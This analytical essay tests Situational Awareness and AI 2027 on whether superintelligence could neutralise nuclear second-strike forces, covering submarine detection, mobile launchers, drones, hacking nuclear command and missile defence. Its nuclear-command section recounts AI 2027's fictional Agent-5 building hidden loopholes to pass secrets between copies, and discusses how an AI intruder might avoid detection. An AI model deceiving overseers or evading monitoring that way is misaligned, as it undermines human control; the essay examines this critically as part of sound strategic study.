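The cube law gives a rough idea of what a century of progress would have to achieve. If magnetic detectors became a thousand times more sensitive than the Chinese one, and software could remove the extra noise, their range would grow from 6 to 60 kilometres. Then 3,000 drones could watch more than ten million square miles. Nobody knows whether such a detector is possible, or whether one small enough for a drone would work outside a laboratory. But the size of the ocean doesn't by itself settle whether submarines could stay hidden, because a large enough gain in range would let a fleet of drones cover it.

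### The steps each text argues

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would speed up military research, which gives some reason to expect better sensors. But he only asserts that they would be good enough to find the quietest submarines. He doesn't name the signal they would detect, so a critic can't check the claim against the distance at which that signal fades.

The rough number of drones in the *AI 2027* footnote fits a force waiting outside ports, and the team's case for fast robot production makes it more believable that factories could supply them. But the footnote gives no evidence that a drone could keep up with a nuclear submarine for weeks, stay hidden from the submarine's escorts and receive the order to attack. Endurance is the easiest of these to test. A single drone that followed a friendly submarine through a full patrol would be better evidence than anything in either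 text.

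## Mobile missiles and the small drones meant to disable them

Even if an attacker found and sank every Russian and Chinese missile submarine, the two countries would still have about 330 road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Situational Awareness extends its claim about finding submarines to these launchers in five words in brackets and gives no separate reason.

*AI 2027* doesn't mention mobile launchers. Its most relevant idea is having Agent-5 analyse intelligence data orders of magnitude faster and more cheaply than people can. That might help an attacker find missile trucks, but not follow them into tunnels or destroy them.

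### Finding, following and destroying a launcher

A full argument would have to show that an attacker could find every launcher, track it despite cover, decoys and dispersal, and reach it before it fired. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani adds that the attacker would have to do all this deep inside enemy territory, within minutes or hours, while also attacking the rest of the arsenal.

AI could plausibly help most with finding the launchers. In the same interview, Winter-Levy says American agencies probably collect more images and signals than their analysts can digest. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Even an approximate position would help, because in most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker fires nuclear warheads at the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area needs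 fewer warheads. This argument is more concrete than any that Situational Awareness or AI 2027 makes.

Following the launchers is harder because it requires nearly continuous imaging. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave the ground visible to satellite cameras only about 30% of the time. They checked a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once less than 1% of the time.

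Radar works at night and through cloud, but it takes many satellites to watch a whole country. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of a 21-satellite system for tracking mobile launchers. The system would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. Imaging it 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. New commercial radar satellites cost only $5–10 million, but each surveys about a hundredth as much ground per orbit. A hundred of them would survey as much ground as one large satellite, for $500 million to $1 billion. By this rough measure, and ignoring inflation, the cost of surveying a given area has fallen by half at most.

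Pimpale is more optimistic. He thinks a state could already build satellites that track trucks continuously across an entire country, and he notes that the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and concluded that cheap countermeasures would probably defeat the satellites anyway.

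Pimpale accepts that the countermeasures are cheap. Within months, a country could cover patrol roads with metal mesh to block radar, add fabric to block cameras and send out decoy trucks. Disguise is another option. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that, even in the sharpest satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Better software might still identify such a vehicle from where it had come from or what travelled with it, but not from its appearance alone.

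The attacker would also struggle to test its methods. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may never practise with all its decoys and disguises in peacetime, so the attacker's software would first encounter some of them during the war. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that scholars vastly underestimate the difficulty of tracking because they assume that the launchers' owners won't hide them as well as they could.

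The 2026 war in Iran provides some practical evidence, although Iran's missiles are not nuclear. After more than a month and thousands of American and Israeli strikes, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. Israeli officials thought about 25% were still operational, not counting buried ones. The American total may include launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, a local American news outlet. In May, The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported an American estimate that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers.

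These estimates may count different things, so they don't show a trend. But even the lowest estimate would be disastrous in a nuclear war, since a quarter of China's 132 launchers would carry 33 missiles. However, the attackers in Iran had no superintelligence and didn't use nuclear weapons, which could destroy trucks over a much wider area.

### Why success at sea would not carry over

Sonar and tailing drones that exposed every submarine would do nothing to find a truck carrying a missile, although Aschenbrenner implies, by writing "similarly", that a method for finding submarines would also expose launchers. Seawater conceals a submarine from radar and cameras, but a pursuer can wait for it in international waters. Any satellite overhead can see a truck on an open road, but the truck can drive under a roof, and air defences protect the country around it. Pimpale notes that a drone patrol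 that would be acceptable at sea would violate a country's airspace on land.

Launchers are also faster. Pimpale says radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. In that time, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres, more than four times as far as a submarine at five knots. The truck does have to stay on or near roads.

A missed launcher can do less damage than a missed submarine, because it carries one missile and a Russian submarine carries 16. But there are many more launchers than submarines. If an attack destroyed 95% of the 330 Russian and Chinese launchers, about 16 missiles would survive, as many as one Russian submarine carries.

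### Two kinds of small drone

Aschenbrenner's millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would have to get behind enemy lines and find the nuclear forces on their own, while the drones smuggled in by *AI 2027*'s attackers would start a few kilometres from their targets. These smuggled drones resemble the explosive drones that soldiers now steer by video, but need no signal.

Range is the main weakness of the mouse-sized drones. Suppose a drone weighs 20 grams and half of that is a battery storing 250 watt-hours per kilogram, about the same as today's lithium batteries. The battery would hold 2.5 watt-hours, enough to run a 2.5-watt motor for an hour. At 36 kilometres an hour, the drone would travel 36 kilometres, but many missile bases in Russia and China are hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Solar cells could recharge it on the way, but that would take time and leave it exposed.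 A larger aircraft could carry it, but air defences would be more likely to detect the aircraft.

A million drones spread evenly over Russia and China would be about five kilometres apart, too far to search both countries without moving around. A billion would be about 160 metres apart, close enough to notice most trucks on the roads. If robot factories could make that many, the drones might find missiles that tunnels and netting hide from satellites, because some drones would be inside or at the entrance.

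A billion drones would be hard to keep secret. Even if people noticed only one in a million, they would find a thousand. Pimpale sees the same problem with hidden ground sensors, since a defender who found one would probably sweep the whole route and find the rest. The defender could also build its own drones to hunt the attacker's, like the bird-sized ones in AI 2027.

The smuggled drones need much less new technology. People carry them most of the way, so a short range is enough, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover the last four kilometres in under two and a half minutes. The risk of discovery comes earlier, while spies are bringing the drones in and hiding them near every base. The attacker also has to know where the targets are, so the drones could attack trucks in a garrison but not trucks that had left for an unknown place the day before.

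### Parked bombers and dispersed launchers

Ukraine used much the same method on 1 June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, recounts how Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and attacked the country's strategic bombers at their bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. By either count, Ukraine damaged part of a major nuclear power's arsenal with cheap weapons that Russian security did not find in time.

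Bombers parked in the open are much easier targets than dispersed launchers. They are large and full of fuel, and satellite pictures show which airfields they use. A launcher may be under a roof, among decoys or on a road it has never used before. Ukraine's attack also succeeded while leaving most of the bomber fleet intact and Russia's nuclear missiles untouched, which would have been a failure for an attacker trying to prevent retaliation.

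Israel's attack on Iran twelve days later is more relevant to mobile missiles. FDD reports that small teams of Israeli agents waited near Iranian air defences and missile launch sites, then sent drones against both and destroyed dozens of missiles. According to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, the drones had reportedly been inside Iran for months, and more than 200 aircraft began striking within minutes of the drone attack. The drones helped the aircraft get through and reduced Iran's first response, but Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel over the following days.

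Smuggling could also help the country under attack. Winter-Levy suggests that a state whose missiles could no longer get through might hide small nuclear weapons in enemy territory, much as Ukraine hid its drones.

### Dozens of surviving warheads, and the best reply

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, discusses miniature drones that would set off small explosions to block missile launches temporarily. Delaney writes that the drones are unlikely to succeed completely, and that "potentially dozens of nuclear warheads" would remain active and likely be fired in retaliation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where he is a researcher, republished the essay, but this is not a formal Institute estimate. The argument is one of many he collected for and against the idea that superintelligence would leave China powerless, and he says he doesn't endorse them all. He still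 thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only America had superintelligence.

Delaney gives no calculation for "dozens", but the number is reasonable. If each of China's 132 launchers carried one warhead, an attack that disabled 80% of them would leave 26 warheads. An attack that disabled 90% of the Russian and Chinese launchers together would leave 33 launchers. Missiles that the drones had only blocked would also become usable again unless another weapon destroyed them first.

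Pimpale's essay gives the best reply. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning could destroy them along with the silos. He estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. China would be especially exposed because it stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The attacker might still find most of any launchers that had already dispersed if it had built its satellites in secret and the defender had not yet put up netting or sent out decoys. Missile defence would then have to stop only one missile from each launcher that escaped.

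This is a serious argument against relying on trucks that stay in their garrisons, but it does little to support either text's claims about drones. Pimpale prefers satellites for finding launchers and thinks drones may be necessary only if the defender builds the most secure kind of tunnel. Drones are slow, air defences can shoot most of them down, and detecting even one would alert the country.

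Pimpale's reply also depends on surprise, which would be hard to achieve in the situations the two texts describe. In *AI 2027*, by February 2028 China is making vague threats of war, and Aschenbrenner expects a losing rival to consider last-ditch attacks. Pimpale himself thinks that a state worried about its submarines might start keeping its launchers on patrol. Moving them during a crisis would be dangerous. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who saw the preparations might strike before the trucks left. China would be safer if it dispersed them early, with warheads mounted, before America had the satellites to follow them. That would make an accident or an unauthorised launch more likely, but an attacker could no longer count on finding the trucks in their garrisons.

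## Nuclear command: hacking, killing leaders and switching weapons off

An attacker who could stop leaders from ordering a launch, or stop the order from arriving, might not have to find a single submarine or truck. The crews would still have their missiles but no instruction to fire them. Discussions of this idea tend to run together four different claims:

- Hacking could shut down a country's armed forces in general. Aschenbrenner asserts this in Situational Awareness. In *AI 2027*, defence officials only ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".
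- Hacking could block or delay a nuclear launch order. Neither text makes this claim.
- Drones could kill the leaders who would order a launch, or frighten them into holding back. Aschenbrenner asserts this, and nobody tries it in *AI 2027*.
- Some new technology could deactivate the weapons from a distance. Aschenbrenner offers this as an example of an unknown paradigm. *AI 2027* has nothing like it.

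An attacker could shut down much of an army without being able to stop a nuclear launch. Armed forces use ordinary computers to manage fuel, spare parts and flight plans, and an attacker who crippled those could win a conventional war, but a missile crew with a working radio and a valid order could still fire. Elsewhere in the chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that superhuman hacking could cripple "much of an adversary's military force". Deterrence could survive that if the nuclear forces still worked.

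Crippling the rest would still be a large advantage. Goldstein and Salib point out that a nuclear threat is credible only when the stakes are high enough to justify risking a nuclear reply. They doubt, for example, that America could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. So a country with superior AI might win many smaller wars while its rivals' nuclear weapons protected only their own territory.

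Aschenbrenner relies on hacking and on threats to leaders mainly when he discusses a lead of months. Hacking suits a short lead because it needs no factories. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that automated research could probably compress a decade of progress in algorithms into less than a year. That is a good reason to expect AI to get much better at hacking soon after it takes over AI research. Whether it could then break into nuclear command systems depends on how those systems work, which he doesn't discuss.

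### Weapons with little to hack

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear weapons may resist interference because they are primitive. The first ones contained no computing equipment, and a nuclear explosion doesn't require any. Missiles are more sophisticated and use microprocessors for tasks such as guidance, but they can also work with technology that engineers in the 1950s would have recognised. The weapons also aren't networked.

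This is a strong objection to remote deactivation by hacking, since a signal cannot switch off a device that isn't set up to receive one. Aschenbrenner would need a new physical effect that works through a silo lid, a mountain or hundreds of feet of seawater, and he doesn't suggest one.

The objection is weaker for the rest of a nuclear force. Missiles can operate on old technology, but that doesn't show that today's missiles do. Even a bomb that nobody can hack is useless for retaliation if the crew never receives a launch order, and Goldstein and Salib accept that advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit those orders.

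### Two isolated AI projects

*AI 2027* describes superhuman hackers attacking an isolated, well-guarded target, though not nuclear command. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, the company closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. This is fairly quick to do and slows progress only a little. A similar theft of its next model would then take more than three months.

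By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, both companies have security meant to withstand a hostile state, and DeepCent works entirely inside its guarded zone. *AI 2027* calls the result a "cyberwarfare deadlock". Each side keeps trying to sabotage the other and partly succeeds. American attacks, and the threat of them, slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to test its data repeatedly for tampering. A footnote cites an older theoretical paper, which the *AI 2027* team reads as predicting that better AI will eventually favour the defender.

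America then regains a small lead. By February 2028 it can assign hundreds of thousands of AI agents to disrupting the Chinese zone, and the slowdown reaches 40%. That figure includes the effort China diverts to its own defences.

A project that loses 40% of its speed needs 20 months to do a year's work. That delay could decide a race between two AI companies, but it would not disable either of them. If so many superhuman agents can only slow one isolated project, it is hard to believe that a similar lead would let them disable an equally well-guarded nuclear command system.

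The comparison is imperfect, partly because nuclear command has a simpler job. A launch order is a short message that has to get through once, whereas an AI project needs a constant supply of chips and electricity, and the most promising attacks in the story exploit what the zone needs from outside. But DeepCent can put its whole project behind one fence, while nuclear command can never cut itself off completely, because it has to collect warnings from satellites and radars and reach crews thousands of kilometres away.

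The two sides in the deadlock are also nearly equal in AI. Even when China is losing 40% of its speed, its AI makes research 150 times faster, compared with 200 times for America's, so very capable AI is defending the Chinese zone. Aschenbrenner is writing about a "pre-superintelligence" military, which would have no such help. Russia lags far behind in AI in the scenario, so it would be a better test of his claim, but *AI 2027* doesn't describe an American cyberattack on Russia.

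Isolation is also a poor defence against an untrustworthy AI that already works inside the system. In AI 2027's race ending, copies of Agent-5 handle classified work on separate, extra-secure computers, but Agent-5 has built in loopholes that let them pass important secrets to the other copies unnoticed. A government that gave such an AI a role in nuclear command would depend on its loyalty, even if the command system were cut off from outside networks.

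### How isolated nuclear command is

Delaney writes that states can thoroughly air-gap their nuclear command, keeping it physically separate from outside networks. He lists this among the reasons even superintelligence might struggle to overcome deterrence. How far each state has actually done this is mostly secret.

The American system is better known than most. Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it consists of more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, fixed and mobile command centres, and communications links. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy added that states use different radio frequencies and software for their backup systems, and that some parts may not be digital. A single software flaw would therefore be unlikely to disable the whole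 system.

Winter-Levy thinks AI could make mobile command posts on land easier to track and command aircraft easier to hit. But AI would do little against a deep bunker, because the attacker may already know where the bunker is and still have no weapon that can destroy it.

Hackers would face other obstacles. Winter-Levy expects a state's nuclear command networks to be among its best protected, and expects the state to defend them with its own AI. An attacker would probably also need access long before the war, and the longer it stayed in the network, the more likely the defender would be to notice. The defender might then take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

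*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a further problem for an AI intruder. Defenders may detect it if it communicates too much with its owner, but if it works alone, it may be confined to the limited memory and computing power of the machines it has entered, while the defenders run larger models on better hardware. An old military computer might not be able to run a capable AI at all. A superintelligence could get round this by writing a small program in advance, which wouldn't need to be intelligent itself. But the program would be limited by what the superintelligence knew about a secret network, and nobody could test it on the real network first.

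The United States, however, plans to connect its nuclear command more closely with the rest of its forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI organising and analysing the information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This weakens any argument that assumes isolation, because governments may give up some of it for speed. It doesn't mean that anyone will put warheads on a network, and the designers may keep the most sensitive links separate. The evidence is also about the United States, the likely attacker in both texts, so it doesn't show how well Russia or China isolate their own systems.

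### Retaliation without leaders

The drone swarms in Situational Awareness could threaten enemy leaders or kill them. A threat leaves leaders able to order a launch, so it succeeds only if they would rather give in. Killing them removes that choice, but the drones would have to reach everyone with authority to launch at nearly the same moment, before any of them could respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems, and nuclear weapons too, especially quickly.

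A country is more vulnerable to an attack on its leaders when only a few people can authorize a launch. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib call this a single point of potential failure, at least until it is clear who has succeeded a dead president. Russia requires a second official to co-sign the president's order. This protects against a reckless leader, but in principle an assassin could also block a launch by killing the second official. In both countries, an assassination could block a launch only until someone else took over.

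Some states have prepared for the death of their leaders. As Lalwani explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, a British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Killing the entire government or hacking every transmitter in Britain would not stop this, because the letter is already on board. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national leadership.

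Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated launch system could also make explicit nuclear threats more credible, because leaders would have limited their own ability to back down. If they are right, a government that feared assassination by drones would have a second reason to automate.

Such a system would also give hackers a new target, since it must rely on sensors and software to determine whether the leadership is dead. Goldstein and Salib consider a version that fires unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. An attacker who cut the links between the leaders and this machine would cause the launch they were trying to prevent. An ordinary breakdown could do the same, and Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous. They also imagine a weaker state threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile where it is stored, hoping that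 fear of nuclear winter would deter an enemy with good missile defences.

China, the rival Aschenbrenner has in mind, would find it hard to adopt these measures quickly, because it keeps most of its warheads in storage and a crew without a warhead can't carry out a letter of last resort. Until that changes, an attack that killed a country's senior commanders might do more damage to China's second-strike force than to Britain's or Russia's. China could reduce the danger by mounting warheads on some of its missiles and giving their crews standing orders, but this would raise the risk of accidents.

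### When a delay is enough

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls hacking the "most plausible pathway" by which AI could affect nuclear command, though he stresses how uncertain this is. An attack might disable early-warning systems or disrupt the transmission of orders. Letters of last resort and backup networks make it hard to prevent retaliation permanently, but he suggests that even a delay could help by giving the attacker time to track submarines and mobile launchers. He and Lalwani still expect deterrence as a whole to survive unless AI advances very fast.

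Pimpale gives delay a larger role. He estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could land at least five minutes before leaders were ready to respond. Hacking and strikes on leaders could delay the response further. Ten more minutes of delay would give the attacker about 15 minutes in all, enough to destroy many silos that the first missiles had missed. A reserve command post that took over after 20 minutes would restore the power to retaliate, but many of the missiles in silos and garrisons would already have been destroyed.

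How much a delay helps an attacker depends on where the weapons are. Missiles in silos and trucks in their garrisons are in known places, so a few minutes could decide whether they survive. Trucks that have already dispersed can keep moving while their crews wait for orders. A submarine at sea can wait for days or weeks, so delaying its orders helps only an attacker who can already find it and has a weapon close enough to sink it.

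Hacking could therefore defeat launch on warning, but the attacker would still have to find and destroy the hidden weapons. This counts against Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of only months might be decisive. The methods he lists for that case don't include the improved sensors and mass-produced interceptors from his main argument. Without them, a successful cyberattack on Russia would leave its submarines at sea intact, and their crews might soon hear from a surviving commander.

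A delay could also have the opposite effect, because a government that suddenly lost its warning satellites during a crisis might assume missiles were already on the way and order a launch by whatever channel still worked. The attacker would therefore have to time the strike to come almost immediately after the hacking began.

### Better hackers on both sides

*AI 2027* forecast that by early 2026 an AI would match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take the team four hours. Success on four-hour tasks would be weak evidence that an AI could defeat a guarded network with many backups, where an intruder might have to stay hidden for months.

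Skilled AI hackers would also help defenders. In AI 2027, copies of Agent-4 constantly attack OpenBrain's own network to find weaknesses, which other copies then repair. A nuclear-armed state could use its AI the same way.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Lalwani urged governments to check their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace. Winter-Levy said such flaws almost certainly exist, but that it is an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

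## Missile defence, surviving warheads and the decision to strike

Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived an attack on submarines, launchers and command posts. Aschenbrenner supports his hopes for it by citing Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which he says the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles.

### What Israel intercepted

The Israeli military's figure of 99% covers everything Iran launched that night. Gambrell (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Iran launched 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. More than half of the "300 missiles" were therefore drones, which are slow and which fighter aircraft can shoot down. The military's spokesman said that no drones or cruise missiles crossed into Israel, but that a few ballistic missiles did (i24NEWS, *IDF says 99 percent of launches intercepted, Iran's attack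 'failed'*).

Russia and China would retaliate mainly with ballistic missiles, so the interception rate for those matters most. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) estimates it from press reports and videos. American officials said about half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed on their own, which leaves 50 to 70 that threatened Israel. Nine or ten hit the ground, so the defences stopped 80 to 87% of those.

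Iran attacked again in October 2024, with 181 ballistic missiles and no drones. At least 32 hit a single air base, but the defenders may have let those fall to save interceptors. Fetter and Wright therefore looked only at the area around Tel Aviv, where they estimated that the defenders intercepted no more than 80 to 86% of the missiles. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor had a 55 to 60% chance of hitting.

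Israel's results have since improved. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* gives an interception rate of 86% for the 12-day war of June 2025. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* counts about 550 missiles and 59 to 64 impacts, and gets nearly the same rate by assuming that a quarter of the missiles malfunctioned.

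In the next war, Iran fired about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel between 28 February and 8 April 2026, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). Israel intercepted 92% of the first 400 or so, according to military figures in JNS's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*. Iran attacked again in June, firing only 11 missiles by the count of the Israeli journalist הלר (2026) in *המערך שוקם, המטחים הצטמצמו*. The military said that evening that it had intercepted every launch so far, according to בן קימון (2026) in *המטח האחרון מאיראן כולל כשני טילים, צה"ל*.

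| Attack | Ballistic missiles fired at Israel | Share stopped | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 | 80–87% | Fetter and Wright, leaving out missiles that failed on their own |
| October 2024 | 181 | at most 80–86% | Fetter and Wright, for the Tel Aviv area |
| June 2025 | about 550 | 86% | Israel Ministry of Defense |
| February–April 2026 | about 650 | 92% of the first 400 or so | Israeli military, in JNS |
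| June 2026 | 11 | all, as of that evening | Israeli military, in בן קימון |

The later rates are official claims and may have been calculated differently from Fetter and Wright's. Still, Israel's defences seem to have performed well, even though half of Iran's missiles in spring 2026 carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and are harder to stop.

The 2026 war is also the closest real test of the combination Aschenbrenner has in mind, in which an attacker destroys most of the launchers and intercepts the missiles that are still fired. By the second week, the United States and Israel said they had cut Iran's missile fire by 90% (Armstrong 2026, *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* links the drop to the air strikes, but adds that Iran may also have been holding missiles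 back. If Israel stopped 92% of the missiles Iran was still firing, less than 1% of the original rate of fire was getting through.

That is an impressive result for a conventional war, but Iran never stopped firing. In November, *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה* (בן ארי, 2026) reported an American estimate that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock.

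Even the best of these rates would be far too low against nuclear weapons. Fetter and Wright calculate that if ten nuclear missiles faced a defence that stopped 85% of them, there would be an 80% chance of at least one getting through. If the defence stopped 92%, the chance would still be 57%. One Hiroshima-sized explosion above Tel Aviv would kill about 100,000 people.

Aschenbrenner's robot factories would, however, address real weaknesses in missile defence. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, July 2026) describes Pentagon warnings about dwindling stocks of American interceptors and a wider Western production crisis. Interceptors also cost more than the missiles they stop. By Fetter and Wright's figures, two of Israel's Arrow interceptors cost $4–8 million, while Iran can probably build a missile for less than $1 million. A country that could make thousands of interceptors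 cheaply would avoid both the shortage and the cost disadvantage.

### Decoys and interceptors in orbit

Defending the United States is much harder than defending Israel. Fetter and Wright point out that intercontinental missiles fly more than twice as fast as the ones Iran fired, and that the United States is about 470 times the size of Israel. The American interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles cost about $70 million each and have hit the target in only about half of their tests, which were highly scripted.

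An intercontinental missile spends most of its flight in space, where there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones. A balloon shaped like a warhead therefore flies alongside the real one, and the defender must either tell them apart or shoot at everything. Fetter and Wright say that any country able to build long-range missiles can also build such decoys, and that no country has shown it can reliably pick out the warheads.

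AI might help the defender tell warheads from decoys. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy suggested that machine learning could do this by combining data from several sensors. But the software would need good data on the decoys, and a rival could hide its decoys or alter its own missile tests to mislead anyone watching. With Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors for each missile, the defender could instead shoot at every object, which is the best argument for having that many. The rival would then add more decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors.

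The defender could avoid most decoys by hitting each missile before it released them, while its engines were still burning. That requires interceptors in orbit, most of which would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Fetter and Wright estimate that about 1,600 would have to be in orbit for one to be in position to engage a single solid-fuelled missile. The number required rises in proportion to the number of missiles launched from the same area. This ratio is close to Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors per missile, though he doesn't mention where his interceptors would be.

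In Pimpale's version, tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors would shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike. At Fetter and Wright's ratio, 50,000 interceptors would allow one shot at each of about 31 missiles launched from the same area. That would do little against a full attack by Russia's 530 missiles, but if a first strike destroyed 95% of them, it would be enough for one shot at each of the 27 or so left.

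Fetter and Wright think that physics rules out a practical defence from orbit, whatever the technology. They are right that the ratio of interceptors to missiles follows from the way satellites move. But an industrial explosion could enable a country to build 50,000 interceptors, or a million. Lasers, which Aschenbrenner also mentions, face limits that more factories would not remove, such as how well a beam travels through the atmosphere.

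### Why more interceptors stop helping

A simple formula shows how far mass production could take a defence. Let *c* be the share of warheads that the defender cannot engage at all, perhaps because decoys hide them or because they arrive from a direction that no interceptor covers. Let *k* be the chance that one interceptor destroys a warhead it can engage, and *n* the number of interceptors fired at each warhead. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, the share of warheads that gets through is:

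*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *k*)ⁿ

The table assumes that each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, slightly below the estimate for Israel in 2024.

| Interceptors per warhead | Share getting through if all can be engaged | If 2% cannot | If 10% cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 2.0% | 10.0% |

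Almost all of the benefit comes from the first ten interceptors, and the next 990 add very little. Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors per missile would therefore be more than enough if the defender could engage every warhead, but they would not make up for an inability to do so.

If a rival fires 50 surviving warheads at a defence that lets 2.1% through, about one would land on average, and the chance of at least one landing would be about 65%. Fetter and Wright calculate that a defence needs a 99.8% chance of stopping each warhead to have a 90% chance of stopping all 50. No number of interceptors can achieve that unless the defender has at least a 99.8% chance of being able to engage each warhead.

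The formula probably overstates the defender's chances, because shots do not fail independently. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the next nine. Fetter and Wright describe warheads set to explode just before an interceptor destroys them. The explosion would blind the defender's radars to the warheads behind.

In *AI 2027*, both countries build better missiles as well as better interceptors. If the missiles dodged more often, so that each interceptor had only a 30% chance of hitting, ten shots would let 4.8% through instead of 2.1%. The defender could offset this by firing 20 shots. But if better decoys raised the share that the defender could not engage from 2% to 10%, extra shots would not help. A country under threat would do best to invest in weapons that the defence cannot engage at all. Russia is already developing one, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which Winter-Levy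 says can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

### The odds of getting everything

A strike needs several operations to work at once, and small chances of failure accumulate. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it destroys all ten about 90% of the time. Russia's missile submarines, mobile launchers and silo missiles add up to 337 separate targets. With a 99% chance against each, the attacker would destroy them all only about 3% of the time. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.97% against each.

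Missile defence greatly improves these odds. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each target and its defences let through 2.1% of warheads, the chance that no Russian warhead would land would be about 90% with one warhead per missile and about 70% with four. This is the best numerical case for Aschenbrenner's combination of methods, and it is much stronger than the case for any single method. The attacker would still face a 10 to 30% chance of a nuclear explosion on its own territory, and the calculation assumes success rates that nobody has come close to achieving.

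Failures may also be linked, as when one trick defeats every sensor that tracks submarines. Such links can raise the chance of a perfect strike. If the method either works against all ten submarines or fails against all ten, the chance of complete success is 99% instead of 90%, but in the remaining 1% of cases the attacker faces the whole fleet.

How much risk an attacker would accept is a political question. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy described a long-running disagreement about it. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American governments have long aimed to limit the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If an attacker reasons as those governments do, AI could make a strike more attractive long before a strike became safe.

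The standard might also depend on who is deciding. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum essay, points out that an AI could restore its destroyed copies from backups and might accept losing 99% of its own side. The essay's author replies that an elected American government would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. Aschenbrenner expects victory "without significant casualties", so his claim has to meet the strictest standard.

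There are also moral limits on a first strike. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did but never attacked it with them. Winter-Levy says this was partly because leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. Pimpale counts this taboo among six obstacles to a first strike, but thinks technology could weaken it. If missiles landed within metres of their targets, much smaller warheads could destroy silos with little fallout, and the death toll might be tens of thousands instead of millions.

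### A plan that nobody can test

An attacker would need evidence for the success rates in these calculations. Engineers need about 300 consecutive successful trials to show with 95% confidence that a method works at least 99% of the time, and about 10,000 to show that it works at least 99.97% of the time. An attacker with cheap robots might manage that many trials against its own submarines and trucks, but those trials would not reveal decoys or disguises that the rival had kept secret.

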